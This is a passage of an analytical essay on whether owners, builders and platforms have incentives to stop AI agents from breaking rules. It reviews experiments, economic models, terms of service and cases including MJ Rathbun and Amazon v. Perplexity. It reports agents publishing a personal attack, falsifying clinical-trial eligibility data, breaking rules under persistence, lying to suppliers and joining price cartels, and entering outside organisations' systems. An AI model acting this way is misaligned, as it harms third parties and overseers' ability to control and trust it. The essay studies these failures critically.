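Handing the task to a person who failed made no significant difference to the reward, but handing it to a machine that failed raised it by about 44 cents. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines more easily than to other people. The evidence for that comparison is weaker, because they tested the effect of delegating separately for people and for machines, not the difference between the two effects. The effect was about 35 cents larger for machines, and a rough calculation from the published figures indicates that chance could easily have produced a difference of that size.

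The participants also judged an honest mistake in a puzzle, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would judge an agent that had cheated someone. And they did not try to exploit the leniency, since 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to a person, again not a significant difference. People who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate, which suggests that they were mostly trying to get the other participant paid.

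### When delegation increases cooperation

In some experiments, people behave better when they act through an agent. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used a game that resembles the problem of preventing climate change. Six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that all six lose everything.

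When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target, compared with 13 of 15 when each player had to choose one of five ready-made agents to play for them, and 7 of 8 when players set the agents' rules themselves. Fewer people than expected chose the agent that never contributed. An earlier version of the study, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), reports that most participants said they wanted the group to succeed.

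There were so few groups that the difference could be due to chance, and the groups without agents came from an earlier experiment. But other studies found differences in the same direction. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them, including one in which people made fairer offers in bargaining games when they acted through an agent they had programmed.

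A likely reason is that setting up an agent commits its owner to a plan. A player who sees others contribute nothing in the second round may stop contributing out of anger, whereas her agent keeps following its instructions. The machine may not be essential, since Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment on fairness in which people behaved just as fairly when they simply wrote down in advance what they would do in every situation.

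These results are compatible with those of the die game, because owners face different incentives in the two games. Suppose a player in the climate game can either contribute 20 units, which ensures that the group succeeds, or contribute nothing. Contributing leaves her with 20 units, while contributing nothing leaves her with 40 if the others make up the difference but only 4 on average if they don't. She therefore expects to do better by contributing if she thinks the others are more than 56% likely to fall short. A selfish player has a reason to choose a generous agent because she would bear part of the harm caused by a selfish agent.

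In the die game, by contrast, the experimenters bore the whole cost of a lie. The couple who lost their table are in much the same position. Delegation seems most likely to help where owners share the consequences and benefit from sticking to a plan, and least likely where the victims are strangers. Even in the climate game, where delegation brought gains, players' final earnings varied more when agents played for them, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

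### Would people keep choosing an agent that cannot cheat?

Like O'Keefe's two companies, an owner may also gain from an agent that others can see will keep its word. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, November 2026) uses a mathematical model, with no experimental data, to study how long such an advantage would last.

Pairs of strangers in the model play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. In Ao and Wu's numerical illustration, a player's material payoff is:

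| | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She cheats | 5 | 1 |

Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always cheat if they can. Other people are conditional cooperators, who get an extra 3 units of satisfaction when both sides cooperate. For them mutual cooperation is worth 6, which is more than the 5 from cheating. They cooperate if they think the other player is at least 50% likely to do the same. But nobody can see which type a stranger is. If only 40% of people are conditional cooperators, a stranger is less than 50% likely to cooperate, so even the conditional cooperators cheat, and everyone gets 1.

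Now each player chooses an AI to act for her. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI leaves the decision to its owner. Each player sees which AI the other has chosen before acting. If a conditional cooperator has an unconstrained AI and meets a player with a moral one, she will cooperate because the moral AI cannot cheat her. A selfish player with an unconstrained AI will take advantage of the moral one.

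Choosing the moral AI can therefore help or hurt a conditional cooperator. She gains 5 when she meets another conditional cooperator who has kept the unconstrained AI, because her choice turns mutual cheating into mutual cooperation. She loses 1 when she meets a selfish person. If 40% of people are conditional cooperators and 70% of those choose the moral AI, she has a 12% chance of meeting a conditional cooperator with the unconstrained AI and a 60% chance of meeting a selfish person. Her expected gain and loss are then both 0.6, and nobody has a reason to switch.

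At this point 28% of the whole population uses the moral AI. Its users earn 1.2 on average, more than the 1 they would have earned without it. But selfish people earn about 2.1, because they cheat everyone and some of their victims cannot cheat them back.

Ao and Wu then assume that a type of person becomes more common when it earns more. Conditional cooperators earn less than selfish people, so their share of the population shrinks. As it shrinks, a user of the moral AI is less likely to meet someone who will cooperate with her, and fewer people choose it. The process stops when conditional cooperators are down to a sixth of the population and nobody uses the moral AI any more. In general terms, with T as the payoff from cheating a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual cheating, S from being cheated, and b as the extra satisfaction, demand disappears when the share of conditional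 cooperators falls to

(P − S) / (R + b − S)

If people can only sometimes see which AI they face, the moral AI loses its appeal sooner, and more conditional cooperators remain at the end. If the moral AI has a small chance of letting its owner cheat, people go on choosing it for longer, because others still trust it and its owner occasionally profits from their trust. The share of conditional cooperators then falls further.

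The outcome can change if people may refuse to deal with one another. Everyone might then choose the moral AI and turn away anyone who has not. Selfish people would choose it too because they would otherwise have nobody to trade with, and both types would earn 3. This supports Desai and Riedl's argument that people stop dealing with agents they cannot rely on. However, Ao and Wu show that the right to refuse does not guarantee this outcome, because selfish people still do better in other equilibria (situations where nobody gains by changing her own choice).

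The prediction that demand falls to zero depends heavily on the assumption that people's characters change in response to what they earn. The model has no timescale, and Ao and Wu assume that preferences change much more slowly than people choose their AI, so the version of the moral AI on sale might change many times before the population did. The more immediate result is that a restricted agent can benefit its owner even when the other side has made no commitment, provided that the other side can recognise the agent, which depends partly on how agents are designed. The model also leaves out bystanders. Its moral AI never cheats the person it is dealing with, but two such agents could still cooperate at the expense of a third party.

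### The case of MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a software developer, while its owner, by their own account, was barely paying attention. Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and reviews changes that outsiders propose on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. According to Willison (2026), an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement in response to a task labelled as suitable for beginners. Shambaugh concluded that an AI had written the code and closed the request.

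The agent replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the post accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had rejected the code because "AI agents aren't welcome contributors", not because anything was wrong with it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the change.

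The owner came forward anonymously later that month. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports the owner's explanation, much of which nobody else can confirm.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The agent proposed code, Shambaugh rejected it, and the agent published a post attacking him | Public posts, and Shambaugh's account |
| The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared | The Decoder, which says that the reason is unclear |
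| The owner wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software | The owner's account alone |
| The owner gave little daily guidance, mostly in short messages | The owner's account alone |
| The owner neither asked for the post nor read it before publication | The owner's account alone, though Shambaugh believes it |
| The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and used models from several companies | The owner's account alone |
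| The text of the agent's personality file | The owner, who published it |

The owner says the agent had instructions to look for software projects, write code, propose changes and check for replies on a schedule. The owner's own messages were questions such as "What code did you fix?" and "Any blog updates?", or the instruction "Respond how you want". The owner says they told the agent to act more professionally when it mentioned that people were reacting badly.

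The personality file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not back down if it was right. The agent's "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". Shambaugh points out that the file contains none of the tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards. He can easily see how an agent with these instructions would write a 1,100-word rant about someone who had rejected its code. The file also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, so the owner may not have written all of it.

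Someone could have written the post and passed it off as the agent's work. 404 Media calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and notes that on Moltbook, a social network for agents, people had often posed as AI. Shambaugh thinks the agent probably acted on its own, but that whether it did hardly matters to the victim, because personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace either way.

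The owner had no obvious use for an attack on Shambaugh. They mainly gained the time saved by not supervising the agent, and whatever interest the experiment held for them. This is a small g in the owner's condition, but the owner's expected losses were smaller still. Nobody had traced the agent to a named person, so a lawsuit or a loss of reputation was unlikely. According to The Decoder, the owner switched between models so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which made tracing harder. The owner also ran the agent on an isolated machine, which protected their personal data, according to the copy of Shambaugh's post in the AI Incident Database. The owner had therefore taken precautions to protect themselves, but nothing in their account suggests that the agent needed approval before publishing anything about other people.

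Conscience had some effect on the owner, who belatedly apologised to Shambaugh "if this 'experiment' personally harmed you". Shambaugh suspects that the owner let the agent keep running after the post because the attention had made the experiment too interesting to stop.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent and criticised him for rejecting the code. He asked the owner to shut the agent down, and its account is no longer active on GitHub. The Decoder reports no other loss to the owner, who remained anonymous.

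## Why would a builder leave rule-breaking in its agents?

When the agent with five accounts gets its owner a restaurant table, its developer benefits because the satisfied owner will probably renew her subscription. The developer therefore gains or loses from a safeguard mainly through what customers pay.

Suppose 10,000 people each pay the developer $20 a month, or $2.4 million a year in total. Blocking duplicate accounts would cost $20,000 a year in engineers' time, and the developer would lose another $48,000 because 2% of customers would leave for a rival whose agent gets more tables. The block would save restaurants and other diners $500,000. Adding it would benefit the developer financially only if the developer would otherwise have borne more than 13.6% of that $500,000 through claims, bans or lost custom. If its customers cared about the rules, the 2% might stay, and the block could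 save the developer as much as it costs.

### Safeguards cost completed tasks

An agent that stops when a rule blocks part of its task hands back unfinished work. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office tasks that can't be finished without breaking a rule. For example, a payment may lack a second signature, or some people on a mailing list may have asked not to hear from the company. A user in a simulated organisation assigns the task and leaves, and nobody who could give permission is available. The agent can do most of the task and report what it left out, or it can break the rule and finish.

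The test has 97 such scenarios, and in each one an agent can fully reach the goal only by breaking the rule. A customer who counted finished tasks would therefore give an obedient agent a score of zero.

Lee and colleagues ran 12 models with public weights, with and without persistence. In the persistent runs, they kept the software's standard instructions about completing tasks and used the opening message to tell the agent not to stop until the work was done. If the agent stopped early, an automatic notice sent it back to work, up to six times.

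| Where the agent meets the rule | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In the persistent runs, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the agent had opened the passage containing the rule, so the agents had not simply missed it. A judging model examined 98 of these violations and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The most common justification was the user's goal.

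Builders deliberately make agents persistent, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is not much use. Lee and colleagues note that guides to writing agents' instructions recommend persistence. They also cite a recent incident in which agents trained to be persistent rarely abandoned a task and increasingly used forbidden methods when they could not solve it. A builder can therefore increase rule-breaking unintentionally by giving customers the persistence they want.

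The gap between the two rows of the table is bad for third parties. A customer who tests an agent by giving it rules will see its best behaviour. The rules she doesn't think to mention include many that protect other people, such as participants in a medical study who later withdrew their consent.

With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of tasks and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. A low figure can mean that an agent did little work, as with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which often used none of its work tools. The test did not include the leading closed models.

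### Do agents that break rules perform better?

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave agents a performance target that honest work could miss, along with flawed checks or editable records that a dishonest agent could exploit to meet it. In one scenario, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify. One model decided, with no evidence, that the other 25 patients' lab results were probably data-entry errors, and overwrote them with values that made the patients eligible.

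Each of the 40 scenarios comes in two versions. In one, the user orders the outcome. In the other, the user only makes clear how desirable it would be. The agent's standing instructions tell it to respect legal, ethical or safety limits in both. Four AI models then judged whether each run contained an intentional violation. These are the results for four of the 12 models tested:

| Model | All runs | Outcome only desirable | Outcome ordered |
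|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Most of the 12 models cheated in at least a quarter of their runs, often without being ordered to reach the target. Li and colleagues compared models with their predecessors and found that violations had become more common in four product families and less common in five. If customers were steadily rewarding either honesty or cheating in such tasks, the trend would probably be clearer.

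Anthropic sells Opus 4.7 commercially, so a builder can evidently offer a leading model that rarely cheats in tests like these, although its clean record over 80 runs is still compatible with failures in up to about 9% of scenarios. A sponsor would not welcome such cheating, because a trial that includes 25 ineligible patients produces worthless data and possibly a legal problem. Builders are more tempted to leave in misconduct that customers like.

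Persuasion is closer to that case, since a seller can profit from a misleading advertisement. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. Each model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. They did the same with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They then set each trained model against its untrained version and had GPT-4o check both models' writing for false or harmful content.

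The table shows results from training the models to also predict the audience's comments. It puts each model's gain beside that model's change in false content, whereas the paper's abstract sometimes pairs figures from different models or training methods.

| Task | Model | Win rate above 50%, in percentage points | Texts with false content, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
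| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six rows, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou checked in one case whether the improvement in persuasion carried over to real people. It did, with participants preferring the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

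Yet most of the gains must have come from changes in the writing other than lies, unless GPT-4o missed a great many falsehoods. GPT-4o detected misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained Llama's sales pitches. Even if every one of those pitches had won, they would account for about 1.3 of the 5.9 points. By the same calculation, false posts account for at most 2.4 of Qwen's 7.5 points on social media. A builder that trains on customers' approval seems to get some dishonesty as a side effect, which it could remove while keeping most of the benefit.

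The experiments with a simulated vending business come closest to measuring profit directly. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs the business for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refunds. The model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Fixing prices or lying to a supplier therefore lowers the score only if doing so loses money.

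*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, the company behind the test, seems to confirm a builder's fear that better behaviour means worse performance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier models, and the testers found none of their deception or power-seeking, but it also scored worse. In the next result, however, Claude Fable 5 was dishonest and also did badly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how it lied to a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In the company's other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Distill Intelligence, a news tracker, summarises its Vending-Bench result as underperformance.

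In the newest of these tests, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models differ in many ways besides honesty, so we can't tell from their balances how much any of them earned by colluding. Running the same model with and without a ban on collusion would be a better test.

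Builders may have easier ways to raise their agents' scores than leaving rule-breaking in. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy in Vending-Bench 2 could make about $63,000 in the year. Even the best models earned only a small fraction of that, including any money they made dishonestly, so they could have made much more through competent buying and pricing.

### How does harm come back to a builder?

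The developer in the booking example didn't fix its agent because it bore so little of the $500,000 in harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine what happens when companies do bear some of the harm, and how the effect spreads from the company that sells a product to the company that trained the AI model inside it. For instance, several travel agencies might use the same company's AI model in their customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancellations damages the reputation of the agency that runs it.

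The companies move in this order:

1. The model provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to do itself.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
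| a | The cost that would remain even with perfect safety training |
| b | The size of the accident costs that training can reduce |
| n | The amount of safety training data the provider uses |
| k | The amount the firm adds |
| ρ (rho), between 0 and 1 | How well the provider's data carry over to the firm's own task |
| β (beta) | How quickly accidents fall as data accumulate |

In the basic version, the firms, not the provider, bear all the accident costs that fall on companies. The provider still has a reason to care about these costs, because firms will pay a higher fee for a model that reduces them.

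Competing firms do more safety training than would maximise their combined profit. Fewer accidents lower a firm's costs, which lets it sell more, partly by taking sales from rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but its rivals lose them, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from them. In an example with five firms, moderately similar products (γ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation) and β = 1, the formulas imply a safety level 53% above the most profitable level for the industry.

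That can be too little safety or too much. In the same example, it is about 3% below the level that would maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare, the sum of consumers' benefit from the products and the companies' profits. If the products are closer substitutes (γ = 0.8), it is about 9% above that level.

The provider may invest too little in safety training because it pays the full cost but collects only part of the value through fees. Suppose it collects half the value through a fixed subscription, and ρ is 0.5, so that four times as much data is only twice as effective. It will then use about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. If it charges by the amount of text processed, it will use even less data, because such fees also discourage firms from using the model.

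Firms that do their own safety training make up the shortfall and reach the same level of safety whatever the provider does. This costs more, because each firm has to collect data that the provider could have collected once for all of them. The provider's choice matters more for a small agent developer that uses someone else's model and can't retrain it. In the economic model, competition between providers lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged.

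In an extension, Tsoy lets the provider bear accident costs as well. If a regulator only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fee by the amount the firms save in damages, and everyone's profits and safety investments stay the same.

Entirely new liability makes accidents more expensive, which encourages safety training. But it also makes the whole business less profitable, so firms produce less and have less to gain from reducing the cost of each unit. Suppose new liability adds 50% to the accident costs that training can reduce. With β = 1, the safety level that firms aim for rises by about 22%. If the liability also covers so many unavoidable accidents that output halves, that safety level falls by about 13%. Liability works best in the model when it targets accidents that the companies can prevent. Legal minimum standards never reduce safety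 in the model, but very strict ones can lead firms to give up on the technology or drive the provider out of business.

These results concern what Tsoy calls lower-impact errors, not catastrophes, and the model leaves out much of the harm discussed here. Accidents affect the firms' choices only through reputational damage and penalties. If the restaurant never finds out who wasted its three tables, its loss is not part of b. If b is zero, the firms do no safety training, however strong the competition. An appendix includes uncompensated harm to consumers in its calculation of what would be best for society, but this doesn't affect what the firms do. Accidents in the model also never earn anyone money, whereas the five false accounts pleased a paying customer.

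A builder is more likely to face consequences for harm its agent causes when the injured party is large enough to fight back, as when Amazon sued Perplexity over its shopping agent.

### Can a builder pass responsibility to its customers?

*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, warns that one of the biggest builders, which it does not name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. OpenAI's services agreement had a similar clause in June 2025. Clause 4.3 made the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they were accurate and suitable for its purposes.

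This clause suits a chatbot better than an agent. A user can read a paragraph of text before using it, but an agent's output may be a payment that has already gone through. Other terms cover actions more directly. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online terms, quotes OpenAI's rules for custom versions of ChatGPT, which make the person who sets one up "solely responsible" for its content, actions and configuration, and for any output based on that content. ConductAtlas also records a warning in Anthropic's consumer terms that actions may not "operate as you intended".

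The rules about custom versions of ChatGPT begin "As between you and OpenAI", so they only settle which of the two should bear a loss. A contract generally can't take away the rights of people who never signed it, so the restaurant could still try to sue either company.

Other builders' terms are similar. An older copy of Anthropic's terms for customers using its models through Amazon's Bedrock service left them to decide whether an output was suitable and whether a person should review it. Splunk, a software company, makes customers primarily responsible for reviewing and approving what its AI features do. According to PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk*, however, Splunk's terms still leave it liable for defects in those features and for its own gross negligence.

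A customer that loses money through an agent's mistake may try to recover it from the builder. Reworked, a trade publication, reports that every major provider of AI to businesses excludes consequential losses (roughly, knock-on costs such as lost profits) and that most cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. Under such a cap, a firm that pays $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000, even if the agent had cost it $500,000.

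By the logic of Tsoy's model, such terms should matter little. A customer that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes will pay less for a careless agent, so the builder loses in fees what it saves in damages. This holds only if the customer expects to pay and can tell a careless agent from a careful one.

Developers often publish little about the safety of their agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information about 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries about safety (56%), compared with 17% of all entries in the index. Only four of the 30 agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four developers sent substantive comments.

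Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers had published and did not test how the agents behaved, so the index does not show that these agents lack safeguards. They also left out safety work on the underlying models. Nearly all the agents use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose makers may have tested them extensively. But a safe model can still break rules if a developer gives it the wrong tools or tells it never to give up.

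Buyers can compare agents' prices and finished tasks more easily than how well the agents obey rules, so a developer that spends money on making its agents obey them may get little credit for it. The developer could publish its test results to attract careful customers, but publishing a failure rate would also give victims' lawyers evidence that it knew about the problem.

### Customers and policies that favour restraint

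Some buyers want an agent that refuses to break rules. In the office scenarios of Lee and colleagues, a company could face serious trouble in court if its agent deleted mailboxes under a legal hold, and a hospital could break privacy law if its agent sent out patients' records. Such customers have good reason to demand audit trails and an off switch, and to drop a supplier that won't provide them. This would benefit patients even if the hospital acted only to protect itself.

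Business buyers therefore do put pressure on builders, but mostly where the law already applies and somebody enforces it. A travel company that fears a fine may insist that its booking agent protect passengers' data, but not ask how many restaurant tables the agent holds and then releases.

Leading builders instruct their agents to follow the law and also set rules for customers, some of which protect third parties. A new version of Anthropic's usage policy, for example, applies from 12 November 2026. According to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), it addresses deceptive campaigns, election interference and surveillance, and requires human oversight of high-impact decisions about people. Few of the people it protects are Anthropic's customers, and enforcing it means turning some business away.

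But the policy governs how people use the models. It deals less with an agent that breaks rules on its own initiative for an owner who asked for nothing improper. While the policy can protect outsiders, it also passes more responsibility to customers. Marks & Clerk point out that a company with a chatbot built on Claude may be in breach because of what its users do.

### Do builders act mainly when the public blames them?

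The strongest evidence that builders will accept serious consequences comes from the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents entered parts of Hugging Face's systems. Dickinson Wright quotes OpenAI's explanation, "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", and says that a model for internal research was mainly responsible. OpenAI has since notified dozens of third parties about its agents' activities. A nonprofit and Florida's attorney general have sued the company, and Florida also named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

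OpenAI has responded to the nonprofit's lawsuit by pointing out that it slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic's models had also entered outside organisations' systems during tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

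These decisions were expensive in an industry where a company can lose its lead by delaying a few months. A builder that cared only about the next quarter's revenue would probably have released the model, but one that looked further ahead might have feared lawsuits and new laws.

In both companies' incidents, however, the builder was also the owner. OpenAI was running its own agents on its own tasks, so it had no customer to hold "solely responsible", and everyone knew whom to blame. In the MJ Rathbun case, by contrast, the anonymous owner switched between models from several companies, and none of them was an obvious target for public anger.

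Builders may act for reasons other than embarrassment. The laboratory incidents were much more serious than a rude blog post, and an agent that ignores its limits inside a laboratory threatens the laboratory itself. A company can also investigate its own agents' records far more easily than those of a customer's agent on a private machine. Any of these reasons could have led to a pause without press coverage.

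Builders have also restrained agents that customers run, in ways that few people would have noticed. Opus 4.7 falsified no records in an imaginary clinical trial, although newspapers were unlikely to blame Anthropic if it had. Anthropic also released Opus 4.8, which was more honest than its predecessors but made less money from vending machines. These results count against the idea that builders restrain agents only to avoid blame, although most customers want honest records anyway.

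Price fixing is a better test of whether a builder will protect outsiders, because the owner profits at other people's expense. The record on price fixing is much less steady. Opus 4.8 still joined some cartels, and in Andon Labs' competition between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed one.

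## Do platforms have reason to stop misbehaving agents?

A platform's controls apply to all agents, regardless of who built them. For example, a limit on page requests at the reservation site would slow any visitor. Whether a platform uses these controls depends largely on how it earns money. A service that distributes or hosts agents usually gains from having more of them, while a site where agents act may gain or lose from each visit.

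### Moltbook and the OpenClaw skill marketplace

Moltbook, the social network for agents where people often posed as AI, opened in January 2026 and within days claimed about 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, then found that outsiders could read its database, which listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. According to Wiz, Moltbook had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI, and one person could register any number of agents with a short program.

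Moltbook closed the security hole within hours of hearing about it, because its members' credentials were at risk. It had much less reason to check who those members were, since a limit of one agent per owner would have cut its advertised membership by almost 99% and probably lost it much of its publicity.

OpenClaw, which runs many of these agents, has a marketplace called ClawHub where people share skills. A skill is a set of instructions, often with some code, that teaches an agent a new task. In February 2026 the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. Most came from a single campaign that tricked owners into installing software that steals passwords. At the time, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish a skill. OpenClaw soon arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, to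 check the skills.

Checking skills slows publication and shrinks the catalogue, but ClawHub had a reason to act because a marketplace will lose users if it lets thieves rob them. It has less reason to remove a skill that opens several accounts on a booking site, because the skill does what its users want and the restaurants and diners who would object don't use ClawHub. A malware scan would probably not flag such a skill either.

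OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026 and said the project would move to a foundation. Meta bought Moltbook in March. Meta has more to lose from a scandal than a new website does, and enough money to be worth suing, which may make it more careful. But it also makes its money from activity on social networks.

### Do agents restrain one another?

Even if a platform pays no one to keep order, its agents might object to one another's misconduct. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) looked for signs of this in an archive of 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents.

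The study classified posts and comments by keyword. A post counted as an instruction if it contained even one cue such as "run", "should" or "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. A comment counted as enforcing a norm if it contained a warning such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". Comments on instructions contained warnings more often than comments on other posts did, and endorsements slightly less often. Insults were rare on both kinds of post.

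Manik and Wang conclude that the agents regulate one another selectively, challenging risky instructions more often than neutral posts. Any such regulation was light. Most comments were neutral or off-topic, and among the rest, endorsements outnumbered warnings. There were so few comments that at least 85% of the posts in the archive must have had none.

The difference could also have other explanations. Posts that tell agents to run something are more likely to concern software, where words like "unsafe" come up often, whatever the writer thinks of the advice. Manik and Wang call the difference significant in their abstract, but they report no statistical test in their results. They acknowledge that they don't know whether any agent followed an instruction, so they can't tell whether a warning ever stopped an agent from following one.

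They assume that autonomous agents wrote everything in the archive, which is doubtful because people could easily post there too. A person may have written some of the warnings or told an agent to be cautious. Even an agent's own warning may come more from its model provider's safety training than from any norm that developed on Moltbook. And a warning about risky code mainly protects other agents and their owners, so it is weak evidence that an agent would object when another agent cheated a restaurant.

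### What does a site gain by keeping agents out?

The sites that agents use have stronger reasons to stop them from misbehaving. An agent can overload a site's servers, expose customers' accounts or place orders that customers later dispute, and the site bears much of the cost. However, a site may also gain from blocking a harmless agent.

Suppose an online shop earns $3 from a sale, and another $2 from advertisers if a person browses its pages before buying. An agent that goes straight to the product brings in only the $3. If the shop blocks the agent, some of its users will buy by hand and the rest will go elsewhere. The shop earns more by blocking the agent whenever

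s·(c + a) > c − h

Here s is the share of users who would buy by hand, c is the income from a sale, a is the advertising income and h is what the agent costs the shop. If the agent costs the shop nothing, the shop should block it when more than 60% of its users would buy by hand. If the agent costs the shop $2 per sale, the threshold falls to 20%. Harm to anyone else does not affect the shop's decision.

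Amazon has advertising income to protect, about $68.6 billion in 2025 according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. It also has competing products. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* mentions two: Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon launched in May 2026, and Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' sites.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

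Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Around late 2024, Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using agents in Amazon's store. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet. Amazon had also told Perplexity before the release that its AI products could not use the store.

The way the Assistant works became central to the case. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, gives the appeal court's description:

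1. A user tells the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's own computer requests the pages from Amazon.

Software can identify itself to a website with a label called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when its Assistant was active. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), this choice was central to Perplexity's dispute with Amazon, because Amazon could have used the label to block the Assistant.

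Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone, in breach of Amazon's terms of service. The complaint also accused Perplexity of covertly entering private customer accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Amazon said it had to build new systems to filter out Comet's traffic. It also argued that Comet's assistant might not choose the best price or product, which would give Amazon's customers a worse experience.

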